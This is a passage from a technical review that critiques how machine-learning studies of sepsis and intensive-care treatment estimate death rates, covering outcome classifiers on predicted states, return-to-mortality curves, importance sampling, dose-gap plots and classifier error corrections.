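where ŝᵢₖ is the k-th generated state. Ten steps cover 40 hours, and a death after that does not enter the count.

Suppose a patient's blood pressure collapsed at her ninth step under the clinicians' treatment. In the step-by-step count, the model's next prediction starts from that collapse, even if the learned policy would have treated her differently from the beginning. In the complete-trajectory count, the model doesn't receive the collapse as input and may fail to predict it.

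The two counts differ widely for the same policy. PosNegDM's proxy mortality is 2.61% when counted step by step, or about 154 of the 5,884 test patients, and 0.18% when counted over complete trajectories, or about 11 patients. Under the clinicians' treatment, 563 died.

### Whether the recommended treatment affects the predicted state

Estimating deaths under a policy requires a next-state model that predicts what follows the treatments the policy recommends. It is doubtful that DualSight does this, because its published algorithm takes the current state and treatment and outputs the next state and next treatment together. The recommended treatment therefore cannot affect the state predicted with it. It can affect only the following state, and only if someone feeds it back into the model.

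The complete-trajectory count feeds the recommended treatment back in, one step late. For the step-by-step count, Tamboli and colleagues write that they input the states of a test trajectory, but they do not say whether the treatments paired with those states are the recorded or the recommended ones. If they are the recorded ones, the headline figure of 2.61% is a forecast of outcomes under the clinicians' treatment and does not depend on the policy's recommendations.

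Tamboli and colleagues also leave unclear how they scored their two baselines, the Decision Transformer and behavioural cloning. Behavioural cloning trains a network to copy clinicians' treatments, in this case only those given to patients who survived. Both baselines recommend treatments, and the researchers say a crucial difference between DualSight and the Decision Transformer is that DualSight predicts the next state. When they trained DualSight without state prediction, they reported its mortality as not available, because the classifier had no usable state to label. Yet they report a proxy mortality for both baselines and say the same classifier produced it.

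The predicted states for the baselines might have come from DualSight or from a separate state predictor for each baseline. DualSight seems less likely, because it had learned to produce states that the classifier labels as survival, and the baselines' proxy mortality is very high. If each baseline had its own predictor, the comparison would mix differences between policies with differences between predictors. The documentation that Tamboli and colleagues published with their code covers installation, a sample dataset and one training command, and does not resolve which was used.

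### The headline results

The table gives the step-by-step results for the test set. "Agreement" is the share of steps, among patients who survived, at which the policy chose the same treatment as the clinicians.

| Policy | Proxy mortality, all patients | Proxy mortality, 563 patients who died | Proxy mortality, 5,321 patients who survived | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PosNegDM | 2.61% | 3.6% | 2.5% | 94.6% |
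| Decision Transformer | 66.6% | 51.5% | 68.2% | 94.3% |
| Behavioural cloning | 56.5% | 46.7% | 57.5% | 95.1% |

Tamboli and colleagues take the 3.6% figure to mean that their policy would have saved 96.4% of the patients who died under the clinicians, or about 543 people. In their abstract, they compare PosNegDM's estimated survival of 97.39% with 33.4% for the Decision Transformer and 43.5% for behavioural cloning, but do not mention that 90.4% of patients survived under the clinicians.

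The baselines' results are hard to believe. Behavioural cloning chose the clinicians' treatment at 95.1% of steps, so its true death rate should be close to their 9.6%, but the method estimates it at 56.5%. Tamboli and colleagues argue that the figures are high because one wrong treatment can kill a patient, but this cannot be the whole explanation. A policy that differs from clinicians at 4.9% of steps can differ at least once in ten steps for at most 49% of patients. Even if every difference were fatal, proxy mortality among the survivors could not exceed 49%, yet the reported figure is 57.5%. The rest must come from the classifier or the predicted states.

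Both baselines also have higher proxy mortality among patients who survived than among those who died. A method that tracked the risk of death should show the opposite.

### Three sources of error

Write M(π) for the true death rate under the learned policy and M(μ) for the observed death rate under the clinicians. M̂(π) and M̂(μ) are the corresponding proxy mortalities, in which the next-state model receives the treatments of each policy. Let A be the share of patients whom the classifier labels as dying when it sees their recorded states instead of predicted ones. The error of the estimate is then exactly

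M̂(π) − M(π) = [A − M(μ)] + [M̂(μ) − A] + [(M̂(π) − M̂(μ)) − (M(π) − M(μ))].

The bracket A − M(μ) is the classifier's error. The classifier is applied to the states of real patients, so a researcher can compare the number of deaths it predicts with the number who died.

The bracketed term M̂(μ) − A is the next-state model's error. The classifier is unchanged, but its inputs are now predicted states. A model trained to minimise squared error, as DualSight was, tends to predict the average of the possible futures. If a patient has an 80% chance of a mean blood pressure of 80 and a 20% chance of a collapse to 50, the prediction that minimises squared error is 74, which matches neither outcome. The classifier may then label the patient a survivor despite the 20% chance of collapse. When the model generates several states in a row, each error carries into the next prediction.

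The last bracket is the error in the estimated effect of changing the treatment, which is the estimated difference between the two policies minus the true difference. If the predicted states do not depend on the treatment, M̂(π) equals M̂(μ) for every policy, and the method estimates the same death rate for a good policy and a harmful one. A next-state model can be accurate and still ignore the treatment, because most measurements change little in four hours and the current state already predicts the next one well.

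A researcher can measure the classifier's error and the next-state model's error on held-out records, but the error in the treatment effect also includes M(π), which the records do not contain.

Suppose that 96 of 1,000 patients died under the clinicians and that 76 would die under the learned policy. From the patients' recorded states, the classifier predicts 130 deaths, an error of +34. From the states predicted under the clinicians' treatments, it predicts 90, so the next-state model contributes an error of −40. From the states predicted under the learned policy, it predicts 85. The estimated effect of the policy is therefore 5 fewer deaths instead of 20, an error of +15. The total error in the estimate of 85 deaths is 34 − 40 + 15 = 9, which is small only because the larger errors partly cancel.

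Tamboli and colleagues report neither A nor M̂(μ). Behavioural cloning is the nearest substitute for M̂(μ), because it copies the clinicians. If its proxy mortality of 56.5% is a fair guide, the classifier and the next-state model together inflate the 9.6% death rate by about 47 percentage points. PosNegDM's proxy mortality is 54 points below that of behavioural cloning, but no policy can lower a death rate of 9.6% by more than 9.6 points, so the estimated effect is too large by at least 44 points. These two errors act in opposite directions and largely cancel, which leaves PosNegDM with a plausible-looking death rate of 2.61%.

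### Severity scores in place of a death label

Other researchers also use a learned patient model but change what it predicts or how they score the result. The Medical Decision Transformer, an earlier adaptation of the Decision Transformer to sepsis, takes a target outcome and a target level of severity as inputs. Its evaluation scored the generated states by severity of illness instead of labelling them as survival or death.

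Wu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *ClinSDT*, also use severity. They train a policy on MIMIC data, using a language model to turn the patient's measurements into short clinical descriptions. A separate network, the forecaster, takes the current state and a treatment and predicts the next state and the change in SAPS-II. This score adds up points for age, vital signs, laboratory results and chronic disease, and a higher total means a higher risk of death. To evaluate a policy, they use it to choose a treatment, use the forecaster to predict the response, and repeat this for five or ten steps. The result is the total predicted change in SAPS-II with the sign reversed, so higher is better.

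The forecaster improves on DualSight's design by taking the chosen treatment as an explicit input when it predicts the next state, which matters for the error in the treatment effect. It also makes ten predictions with different parts of the network randomly switched off. The spread of these predictions contributes to an uncertainty score, which the researchers use during training to discard treatments whose effects the forecaster cannot predict well. A severity score also reflects gradual improvement, which a death label misses unless the patient crosses the classifier's boundary.

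On MIMIC-III, ClinSDT's estimate after ten steps was +8.75, compared with +2.94 for the best baseline, a value-learning algorithm, and −0.22 for behavioural cloning. On MIMIC-IV, ClinSDT scored +0.45 and the best baseline +0.10. However, the researchers scored each method with its own forecaster, which they kept training alongside that method's policy, and they acknowledge that the scores do not come from a shared clinical environment. A higher score may therefore mean a better policy or a more optimistic forecaster.

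ClinSDT and the Decision Transformer both need a target for future reward, and the researchers took it from the test patient's own record. The target is the patient's later improvement in SAPS-II, scaled and discounted. This favours the two policies because it gives them information about the future that the other four methods don't receive and a clinician at the bedside would lack. The ten-step results also cover only the 1,966 of 2,786 MIMIC-III test patients with at least 11 recorded steps, which excludes anyone who died or left earlier.

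PosNegDM's agreement with clinicians also looks unusually high next to ClinSDT's. On MIMIC-III, PosNegDM matched the clinicians' treatment 94.6% of the time, while the first choice of ClinSDT's policy matched it about 47% of the time, although both choose among 25 treatments. PosNegDM's input features include the medications and fluids a patient received. If these come from the same four-hour window as the treatment the model has to predict, the input already reveals that treatment.

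### A patient model that responds to inserted treatments

The digital twin in *EHR-MPC* still uses an outcome classifier, but places it after a much more detailed patient model. Its data come from 36,930 intensive care patients in eight Mass General Brigham hospitals. Each record becomes a long sequence of coded events, such as a laboratory result, a drug dose or the passing of four hours. A transformer learns to predict the next event from the earlier ones, as a language model predicts the next word.

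To simulate a treatment, the researchers insert the drug's code into the patient's sequence and let the model generate the next 24 hours. A small network then estimates the risk of death from the model's internal representation of the simulated patient. On held-out patients its AUROC was 0.935, meaning that a randomly chosen patient who died had a higher estimated risk than a randomly chosen survivor 93.5% of the time. At each decision the system simulates several options and recommends the one with the best predicted outcome. It plans again when the patient's new measurements arrive.

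The researchers force the treatment into the input, so they can test whether the predictions respond to it. They took patients with a SOFA score of at least 6, inserted between 1 and 20 entries for a drug, and recorded the predicted risk of death. The table shows five of the ten levels.

| Entries inserted | 1 | 4 | 10 | 15 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steroids | 0.38 | 0.41 | 0.37 | 0.22 | 0.12 |
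| Vasopressors | 0.49 | 0.58 | 0.73 | 0.62 | 0.52 |
| Antibiotics | 0.44 | 0.44 | 0.41 | 0.47 | 0.50 |

This is a direct check on whether the treatment affects the prediction, and Tamboli and colleagues report nothing like it. The treatment does affect the prediction here, at least for steroids and vasopressors, but the model may not have the effects right. *EHR-MPC* describes the steroid response as a consistent decrease, although the risk rises from 0.33 at two entries to 0.41 at four. The fall to 0.12 at 20 entries would be a remarkably large benefit, whereas the review of trials that the paper cites concluded only that steroids probably reduce deaths. The risk also rises with the first ten vasopressor entries, perhaps because clinicians give these drugs to the sickest patients.

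The researchers also tried to keep the policy from benefiting from quirks of the model that scores it. They planned treatments with a version of the twin saved 40% of the way through training and scored them with a later version. The policy still did better than the clinicians, though its performance fell modestly, more for mortality than for SOFA. Their conclusion that this rules out mere exploitation of a shared model seems too strong, because the two versions have the same design and learned from the same records, so they probably share many errors. Elsewhere the researchers acknowledge having no guarantee that the twin has identified how patients respond to treatment.

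They also evaluated the policy by weighted importance sampling, and they regard agreement between the two methods as stronger evidence than either alone. The twin's policy did better than the clinicians under both methods. A value-learning algorithm did as well as the twin's policy under importance sampling but worse in the simulations. The twin's policy also recommended more steroids than clinicians gave, which fits trial evidence from outside the records better than the value-learning algorithm's advice to give fewer.

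### A language model that consults a patient model

In *ClinSDT* and *EHR-MPC*, the patient model both helps to choose treatments and scores them. *Agentifying Patient Dynamics within LLMs through Interacting with Clinical World Model* (Wu, Yan and colleagues, 2026) separates these roles. Its system, SepsisAgent, is a language model that proposes several doses of fluids and vasopressors, uses a learned patient model to predict what would follow each one, and then decides. The last stage of SepsisAgent's training is reinforcement learning inside the patient model. The final evaluation uses reweighting and doubly robust estimates on recorded patients, along with measures of guideline adherence and unsafe dosing.

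The patient model was trained on 20,092 intensive care stays in MIMIC-IV. It summarises the patient's whole history, whereas DualSight uses only three steps, and it takes the proposed treatment as an explicit input. One part predicts the state four hours later, and another predicts the clinical outcome from a longer stretch of states and treatments. The outcome predictor's AUROC was 0.804, well below the 0.935 of *EHR-MPC*, although the two studies cover different patients and predict from different information.

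Wu, Yan and colleagues tested whether access to such a model improves decisions by itself. They gave it to three general-purpose language models, without further training, on 725 test stays. The doubly robust estimate rose from 6.13 to 7.61 for GPT-4.1-mini and from 8.32 to 8.78 for o3, but fell from 8.17 to 4.05 for Gemini-3-Flash. All three chose excessive doses slightly more often when they could consult the patient model. The researchers suggest that a language model not trained to use the patient model may misread the simulated responses and choose treatments that improve the patient's condition over the next few hours at the expense of the longer term. They give this as their reason for training SepsisAgent to use the model, and the trained agent scored higher than every baseline they tested.

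Because the agent is scored on recorded patients, it cannot get a high score simply by steering simulated patients into states that its own patient model rates highly. However, the evaluation has the problems of off-policy estimators. For example, GPT-4.1-mini without the patient model overdosed in 2.18% of decisions, compared with 0.19% for clinicians, and followed the sepsis guidelines 80.59% of the time, compared with 94.76% for clinicians. Its doubly robust estimate was still higher than the clinicians', at 6.13 to 5.06.

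## Converting an estimated value into a death rate

A clinician can't tell from a doubly robust estimate of 6.13 how many patients would survive. The number depends on the rewards the researchers chose, often a large one for survival and small ones for changes in organ function. Many studies therefore convert a policy's value into a death rate with a return-to-mortality curve, where *return* means total reward. The curve is a more common proxy than an outcome classifier, and it needs no next-state model.

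### Building and reading the curve

1. Fit a model of future reward to the recorded care. For each recorded state and treatment, it estimates the total reward to come if clinicians choose every later treatment too.
2. Apply the model to the test patients and sort the resulting values into bins.
3. Compute the death rate in each bin. Some studies count every four-hour step of a stay separately, and others count each patient once.
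4. Estimate the learned policy's value, usually by doubly robust estimation.
5. Find that value on the curve and read off the death rate.

Here is an example with invented numbers. Survival earns +15, death earns −15, and each of 1,000 test patients counts once.

| Value of the recorded care | Patients | Deaths | Death rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| −5 to 0 | 50 | 30 | 60% |
| 0 to 5 | 150 | 60 | 40% |
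| 5 to 10 | 400 | 64 | 16% |
| 10 to 15 | 400 | 24 | 6% |

In total, 178 patients (17.8%) died. Plotting each bin's death rate at the bin's midpoint and joining the points with straight lines gives a curve. If the learned policy has an estimated value of 10.5, it lies three-fifths of the way from 7.5 to 12.5, where the death rate falls from 16% to 6%, so its estimated death rate is 16 − 0.6 × 10 = 10%.

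Part of the apparent fall in deaths, from 17.8% under the clinicians to 10% under the learned policy, comes from the shape of the curve. The curve is steep for the sickest patients and flatter for the rest, so the death rate at the average value is lower than the average death rate. The clinicians' average value is 8.25, taking each patient at the middle of the bin, and the curve gives a death rate of 14.5% at that value. Reading both death rates off the curve makes the comparison fair and reduces the fall from 7.8 percentage points to 4.5.

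### From the first curve to recent studies

Raghu and colleagues proposed the method in their 2017 study. Their curve came from 3,580 test patients, with rewards of plus or minus 15. The clinicians' value of 9.87 corresponded to a death rate of 13.9%. The better of two learned policies had a value of 10.73, which corresponded to 11.2%, or 2.7 points lower. The study's headline figure, a reduction of up to 3.6 points from a baseline of 13.7%, is that difference plus the error margins of both estimates. Subtracting the margins instead gives the lower end of the range, 1.8 points.

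The curve gave a death rate of 13.9% under the clinicians' treatment, close to the 13.7% of patients who died, and Raghu and colleagues took this as confirmation. This is a weak test because the same patients supplied both the curve and the observed death rate, so a nearly straight curve has to give about the right answer for them. The match provides no evidence about a policy that nobody followed.

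Later studies applied the method to sepsis and to other treatments:

- Wu, Li and colleagues (2023), in *A value-based deep reinforcement learning model with human expertise*, introduced WD3QNE, a sepsis algorithm that learns from clinicians' own choices when a patient's SOFA score is below 5.
- Xu, Perera and colleagues (2025), in *medDreamer*, trained a sepsis policy partly on patient courses that a learned model had generated.
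- Tan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *DeepEN*, trained a policy that sets calories, protein and water for tube-fed patients in intensive care.
- Liu, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning to Optimize Ventilator Settings for Patients on Invasive Mechanical Ventilation*, trained EZ-Vent, which recommends ventilator settings.

The table compares their results with those of the 2017 study and *Smart Imitator*.

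| System | Treatment | Death rate given for clinicians | Death rate estimated for the learned policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raghu and colleagues | fluids and vasopressors | 13.9% | 11.2% |
| WD3QNE | fluids and vasopressors | 16.7% | 2.2% |
| *Smart Imitator* | fluids and vasopressors | 21.4% | 11.9% |
| medDreamer | fluids and vasopressors | about 23.4% | 14.3% |
| DeepEN | tube feeding | 22.8% | 18.8% |
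| EZ-Vent (eICU data) | ventilator settings | 14.3% | 12.1% |

### High values that few patients had

WD3QNE's estimated survival rate of 97.81% implies that the policy would prevent about 87% of the deaths that occur under clinicians. Its estimated value is 23.63, and the reward for survival is 24. Each one-point fall in the SOFA score also earns 0.6, but nearly every patient would have to survive for the average to be this high. The clinicians' value is 14.11, so the researchers read the survival rate from the curve at a value far above the average of the patients whose records produced it. A recorded patient with a value near 24 was probably already close to recovery, and the researchers apply that patient's chance of survival to the whole cohort.

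The estimated survival also depends on the choice of curve. Wu and colleagues trained some algorithms on 45 measurements per patient and others on 37 of them, and drew a separate curve for each set. One algorithm had almost the same value with 45 measurements (20.17) as with 37 (20.20), but its estimated survival rose from 88.33% to 93.59%. This gain of more than five percentage points therefore came almost entirely from switching curves, although Wu and colleagues attribute better performance to the smaller set of measurements.

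The researchers also tested WD3QNE on 1,500 patients from eICU, a database covering many American hospitals, and estimated survival at 95.83%. They give no survival figure for the clinicians in that group, so the result can't show an improvement over them. The eICU estimates and the 37-measurement estimates from MIMIC-III lie on a single rising line (for example, an estimated value of 20.74 corresponds to 94.27% survival in eICU, and 20.92 to 94.29% in MIMIC-III), which suggests that the researchers reused the MIMIC-III curve. If so, they estimated in-hospital deaths at other hospitals from a curve based on deaths within 90 days at one Boston hospital.

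### Overestimated values become lives saved

Algorithms that learn treatment values tend to overestimate them, especially for treatments that clinicians rarely gave, and then recommend the treatments with the highest estimates. This is a form of the winner's curse. The curve converts the overestimate into a death rate that is too low. In the invented example, suppose the learned policy has the same true value as the clinicians, 8.25, but an estimated value of 10.5. The curve then shows 4.5 fewer deaths per 100 patients, although the policy would not prevent any.

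The curve can also hide an otherwise obvious error, such as the implausibly high value estimated for the learned policy in the sepsis model of Gottesman and colleagues. The lowest death rate on a curve is that of its last bin, so if a policy in the invented example had an estimated value of 20, which no patient could earn, a researcher who used that bin would report a death rate of 6%.

A simple safeguard is to compare each estimated value with the maximum achievable return. *Ensuring Safety in Automated Mechanical Ventilation through Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) does this for ventilator policies by marking that maximum on its plot of estimated values. It still reports an estimated death rate of 16% for its own policy and treats a correlation of −0.49 between value and mortality as a sign of quality.

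### An association between value and death

That correlation, like the downward slope of the curve, mostly reflects how ill the patients were. A 35-year-old with a mild infection and an 80-year-old with failing kidneys would fall into different bins even if both received ideal care. The curve shows that patients with better prospects die less often. Using it to estimate the death rate under a learned policy assumes that better treatment moves a patient along the curve in the same way as being younger or less ill.

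Tan and colleagues defend the method by saying that it uses returns only to order and calibrate patients, and so avoids simulating what would have happened under other treatments. The calibration corrects a model that puts the value of clinicians' care on the wrong scale. However, the learned policy's value comes from a different estimator, which already has to estimate the outcomes of treatments that patients did not receive. The curve carries any error in that estimate into the death rate. If the estimate is right and survival is the only reward, simple arithmetic gives the death rate without a curve.

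DeepEN is nevertheless the most careful application of the method. The curve gives clinicians an estimated death rate of 22.8%, close to the 22.5% of test patients who died. A policy that imitates clinicians should have a similar rate, and here it does, at 22.6%, unlike the imitation policy scored by PosNegDM's classifier. Random feeding has the highest estimated death rate, at 28.7%.

The estimated benefit of DeepEN's policy depends heavily on the reward. Tan and colleagues gave extra reward for keeping glucose, phosphate and sodium in range, and varied its weight. With no extra reward, the estimated death rate was 22.1%, plus or minus 1.3 points, hardly different from the clinicians' rate. It fell to 18.8% at a weight of 0.2, the setting they chose, and rose again to 22.0% at 0.5.

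In EZ-Vent's eICU data, 18.2% of patients died, but the curve put the clinicians' death rate at 14.3%. This error of 3.9 points is larger than the policy's estimated benefit of 2.2 points. The curve's shape may explain some of the error, as in the invented example. Liu and colleagues list the 14.3% as observed mortality. Their estimate for random ventilator settings is 15.2%, also below the actual rate. On MIMIC-IV, the estimate for clinicians was much closer, at 30.6% against an actual 31.1%, and the policy's estimated benefit was 1.5 points.

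The reported uncertainty is often too small. In Xu and colleagues' sepsis results, the 95% interval for one competing algorithm's death rate runs from 19.38% to 19.39%. Even with all 21,233 patients in the study, chance alone would make the interval about one percentage point wide. The interval for medDreamer, 14.6% to 17.5%, doesn't contain its own estimate of 14.25%. The paper's introduction gives the reduction in sepsis deaths as 11.19%, while its table implies about 9.2 percentage points.

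### When the curve and reweighting disagree

Many of these studies also report importance sampling estimates, which can lead to the opposite conclusion from the curve. The table gives the sepsis results from *Smart Imitator*. The second column is a weighted, per-decision importance sampling estimate, for which higher is better. The effective sample size here counts treatment steps, not patients.

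| Policy | Importance sampling | Effective sample size | Estimated death rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinicians | 9.40 | 37,915 | 21.36% |
| ACIL | 0.83 | 545 | 17.29% |
| D3QN | 3.47 | 1,266 | 14.76% |
| POfD | 3.85 | 91 | 18.63% |
| IC-GAIL | 7.44 | 251 | 18.25% |
| NFQ | 12.80 | 80 | 16.04% |
| Smart Imitator, first version | 19.66 | 733 | 12.15% |
| Smart Imitator, second version | 20.40 | 860 | 11.87% |

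Importance sampling estimates that D3QN, a value-learning algorithm of the kind Raghu and colleagues used, earns little more than a third of the clinicians' reward, but according to the curve it would prevent almost a third of the deaths. The two methods conflict in the same way on ACIL, POfD and IC-GAIL, which learn partly by imitating clinicians. All seven learned policies do better than the clinicians according to the curve, but only three do according to importance sampling.

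A policy could save lives and still earn less total reward if it did worse on the smaller rewards for organ function. That might explain a slight disagreement, but it is not a convincing explanation for a result like ACIL's. Importance sampling could be the unreliable measure, since even D3QN's effective sample size is only 3% of the clinicians' steps. But D3QN has the largest effective sample of any learned policy in the table, so its low score is harder to dismiss than NFQ's high one, which is based on 80 steps.

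Which baseline looks strongest also depends on the measure. Perera and colleagues report that their method, Smart Imitator, lowers estimated mortality by 19.6% compared with the best baseline, D3QN. Elsewhere they describe D3QN as unable to tell good strategies from poor ones because its importance sampling score is low. NFQ has the best importance sampling score of the baselines, but the curves for NFQ, POfD and IC-GAIL sometimes slope the wrong way, with more deaths at higher estimated values.

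In the medDreamer results, five of the six competing algorithms also score below the clinicians on the same form of importance sampling, yet all five have lower estimated death rates than they do. One of the five, MBRL-GMM, gets the same score as random treatment, and Xu and colleagues conclude that it has not learned a meaningful model of patients. Its estimated death rate is nevertheless 17.53%, about six percentage points below the clinicians'. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that estimated returns may not fully capture clinical benefit, and that nobody has observed the outcomes their policy would produce.

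### Deaths plotted against the gap in dose

Another common proxy doesn't use the value estimate. For every time step, the researcher takes the difference between the dose the patient received and the dose the policy recommends, then plots the death rate against that difference. If the plot has a U or V shape with its lowest point at zero, patients died least often when clinicians gave the dose the policy recommends. Supporters read this as evidence that the policy is good.

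Raghu and colleagues used the plot alongside their curve in 2017, and the two measures disagreed. The policy with the lower estimated death rate, 11.2%, had no dip at zero for fluids. Mortality fell as the gap widened, and the researchers called this policy weaker on fluids. The other policy, at 12.8%, had a clear dip at zero.

Gottesman and colleagues then showed that a U-shaped plot is not evidence that a policy is good. They drew the plot for a policy learned from sepsis records and got the expected U for both drugs. They also drew it for two policies that no clinician would want, one that chooses treatments at random and one that never gives fluids or vasopressors. Both produced the same kind of U, and for vasopressors the three plots were indistinguishable.

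The never-treat policy always recommends a dose of zero, so the gap between its recommendation and the dose the patient received is just that dose. Clinicians give higher doses to sicker patients, who die more often, so deaths rise with the gap.

The other policies resemble this one because researchers usually divide doses into levels at the quartiles, and most doses are small while a few are very large. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the typical fluid doses at levels 1 to 4 are 50, 200, 500 and 3,000 mL. On an axis that runs to several litres, a recommendation at any of the first three levels is close to zero, so the gap is again roughly the dose the patient received. The gap differs much from that dose only when the policy recommends level 4.

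Levels of equal width would avoid this problem, but nearly all patients would then fall into the lowest few, leaving little data on the most severe cases. Gottesman and colleagues advise against such plots and suggest asking clinicians whether the recommendations make sense.

*Smart Imitator*, medDreamer and EZ-Vent all still treat a V shape in these plots as a sign of an effective policy. EZ-Vent plots the gap in dose levels instead of raw doses, which removes the distortion from a few very large doses, but sicker patients still receive different settings from healthier ones. In medDreamer, the V appears for patients with low and medium SOFA scores but not for the sickest. Xu and colleagues suggest the reason may be that current treatment of severe sepsis is poor. If so, a missing V reflects poor treatment by clinicians rather than a poor policy, so neither a V nor its absence could count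 against medDreamer.

*Learning Preference-Based Objectives from Clinical Narratives for Dynamic Sepsis Treatment* (2026) includes a random policy as a control, to check that links between agreement and outcome don't arise from variation in treatment alone. Tan and colleagues also adjust for age, sex, weight and SOFA score. After adjustment, each extra unit of average distance between a patient's feeding and DeepEN's recommendation was associated with about 2.9 times the odds of death. Distance from a random policy had no clear association with death.

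Random treatment is an easy control to beat, because distance from random recommendations is largely noise. A policy that always recommends the lowest dose would be a harder one, since distance from it is the dose the patient received. After adjustment for four patient characteristics, greater distance from a policy that imitates clinicians was associated with lower odds of death, by a factor of about 0.42. This is more likely because the four characteristics don't capture everything that affects both feeding and survival than because patients did better when their care departed from usual practice. For example, staff may cut back feeding as a patient deteriorates, which would increase the distance from a policy that recommends more food, even if the extra food would not have helped.

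## What a classifier's accuracy says about its mortality estimates

Tamboli and colleagues rely on their outcome classifier because its *accuracy*, the share of test cases it labelled correctly, was 96.7%. Since most patients survive, a classifier can have high accuracy while missing many deaths. Accuracy also doesn't show whether the errors raise or lower the estimated death rate.

### Sensitivity and specificity

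*Sensitivity* is the share of deceased patients whom the classifier labels as dying. *Specificity* is the share of survivors whom it labels as surviving. The survivors it labels as dying are false alarms.

PosNegDM's test set has 5,884 patients, of whom 563 died. Labeling every patient a survivor gives an accuracy of 90.4% and a specificity of 100%, but a sensitivity of zero and an estimated death rate of zero.

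An accuracy of 96.7% means about 194 errors. Tamboli and colleagues do not report how many were missed deaths and how many were false alarms. The figures below are calculated from the paper's published counts and do not appear in the paper itself.

| How the 194 errors divide | Sensitivity | Specificity | Patients labelled as dying | Estimated death rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All missed deaths | 65.5% | 100% | 369 | 6.3% |
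| Half of each | 82.8% | 98.2% | 563 | 9.6% |
| All false alarms | 100% | 96.4% | 757 | 12.9% |

The accuracy is the same in every row, but the estimated death rate runs from 6.3% to 12.9% in a group where 9.6% died. That range is almost as wide as the seven-point drop from 9.6% to the 2.61% reported for PosNegDM. The calculation counts each patient once. If Tamboli and colleagues measured accuracy over four-hour states instead, the ends of the range depend on how many of those states came from patients who died.

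### Discrimination and calibration

Many classifiers output a risk between 0 and 100% before assigning a label. *Discrimination* is how well these risks separate patients who die from patients who survive. The usual measure is AUROC, where 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. Tamboli and colleagues do not report it. The sepsis model in *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (2026) estimates a patient's risk at each time step as the death rate among the 100 most similar past cases, and its AUROC was 0.742.

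AUROC depends only on the order of the predicted risks. If every predicted risk is below 50%, doubling them all leaves the AUROC unchanged but doubles the predicted number of deaths. Estimating the number of deaths therefore requires *calibration*, meaning, for example, that about 10% of the patients with a predicted risk of 10% die.

A calibrated model can still give the wrong number of deaths if the researcher converts its risks into labels and counts the labels, as PosNegDM does for its proxy mortality. Suppose 1,000 patients each have a 10% risk of death. A calibrated model predicts 10% for each of them, and these risks add up to the expected 100 deaths. If the researcher labels a patient as dying only when the predicted risk exceeds 50%, the count is zero.

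### How false alarms add up over a stay

PosNegDM's method counts a patient as dead if the classifier labels any of up to ten predicted states as death. If the classifier wrongly labels a share f of survivors' states, and its errors are independent, the share of survivors it counts as dead after n states is

1 − (1 − f)ⁿ.

| False alarms per state | Survivors counted as dead after ten states |
|---|---|
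| 1% | 9.6% |
| 3.65% | 31% |
| 8.2% | 57.5% |
| 10.8% | 68% |

With 96.7% accuracy, the false-alarm rate can be at most 3.65%, which would require all 194 errors to be false alarms. At that rate, even a classifier that caught every real death would estimate the clinicians' death rate at about 38%, four times the true figure. The 1% row shows that a classifier can also match the observed death rate without having learned anything about illness. One that labelled 1% of all states as death at random would give a proxy mortality of 9.6%, exactly the observed rate.

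The classifier's errors on successive states of one patient are probably not independent, because the states are similar. If it wrongly predicts death for the same survivors at every step, a false positive rate of 3.65% per state is also 3.65% per patient. Over ten states, the rate per patient is at most ten times the rate per state, or 36.5%, regardless of how the errors overlap.

This limit helps to explain the results for PosNegDM's two baselines. Behavioural cloning had a proxy mortality of 57.5% among survivors, so the classifier must have labelled at least 5.75% of their predicted states as death. The Decision Transformer had a proxy mortality of 68.2%, which implies a rate of at least 6.8%. Both rates are well above 3.65%. Unless many of the survivors would have died under these policies, the classifier's false alarm rate was higher on predicted states than it can have been on recorded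 ones.

Accuracy per state and accuracy per patient can differ greatly. Schuler, Bhardwaj and Liu (2020), in *Performance metrics for intervention-triggering prediction models do not reflect an expected reduction*, examined a hospital warning system that calculates every hour the risk that a patient will deteriorate within 12 hours. With an alert threshold of 4%, the system would have raised 406,987 hourly alerts, and patients deteriorated within 12 hours of 7.1% of them. When the researchers counted only the first alert in each stay, 61,753 remained, and 13.5% of those patients later deteriorated. They recommend counting first alerts when a model makes repeated predictions. PosNegDM counts in the same way, because one death label settles the patient's outcome, so the relevant sensitivity and specificity are measured per patient over the whole stay.

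### Checks against known answers

A method for estimating death rates should be roughly right where the answer is known. The baselines nearly provide such a test because they copy the clinicians closely. Yet the method estimates about 3,320 deaths for behavioural cloning and 3,920 for the Decision Transformer, compared with 563 under the clinicians.

The baselines also fail a second check. For both, the method predicts a higher death rate among survivors than among patients who died, so its labels are worse than chance at telling the two groups apart. The test set has 563 deaths, and the gap for behavioural cloning is about five times its standard error, so this result is very unlikely to be due to sampling error.

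One possible explanation is that the labels on predicted states are mostly noise and that patients who died had shorter stays. At 8.2% false alarms per state, ten states would give the 57.5% found among survivors, and between seven and eight states would give the 46.7% found among those who died. Tamboli and colleagues do not report how long each group stayed, so this is a guess.

PosNegDM's result may provide a third check. Tamboli and colleagues leave unclear whether the model received the recorded treatments. If it did, the policy saved none of the 563 patients who died, and the method's sensitivity to real deaths is 3.6%, the share of those patients it labelled as dying.

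### Correcting a death rate for the classifier's errors

Epidemiologists have long faced the same problem with imperfect diagnostic tests, and Rogan and Gladen published the standard correction in 1978. Edwards, Zivich and colleagues (2026), in *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification*, derive it in a few lines. Let M be the true death rate, L the share of patients labelled as dying, Se the sensitivity and Sp the specificity. The labelled patients are the deaths the classifier catches plus its false alarms:

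L = Se × M + (1 − Sp) × (1 − M).

Solving for M gives

M = (L + Sp − 1) / (Se + Sp − 1).

In the all-false-alarms row of the first table, L is 12.9%, Se is 100% and Sp is 96.4%. The formula gives 9.6%, the true death rate. The formula fails if Se + Sp equals 1, because the classifier then predicts death at the same rate for patients who die and patients who survive, so L contains no information about M.

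The corrected figure can be very uncertain. Edwards and colleagues apply the formula to a survey in East Africa in which 12 of 225 pregnant participants, or 5.3%, had a positive rapid test for HIV. With a sensitivity of 94.1% and a specificity of 96.9%, the corrected prevalence is 2.4%. The standard error is 3.7 percentage points, larger than the estimate, mainly because the specificity was estimated from only 32 uninfected people.

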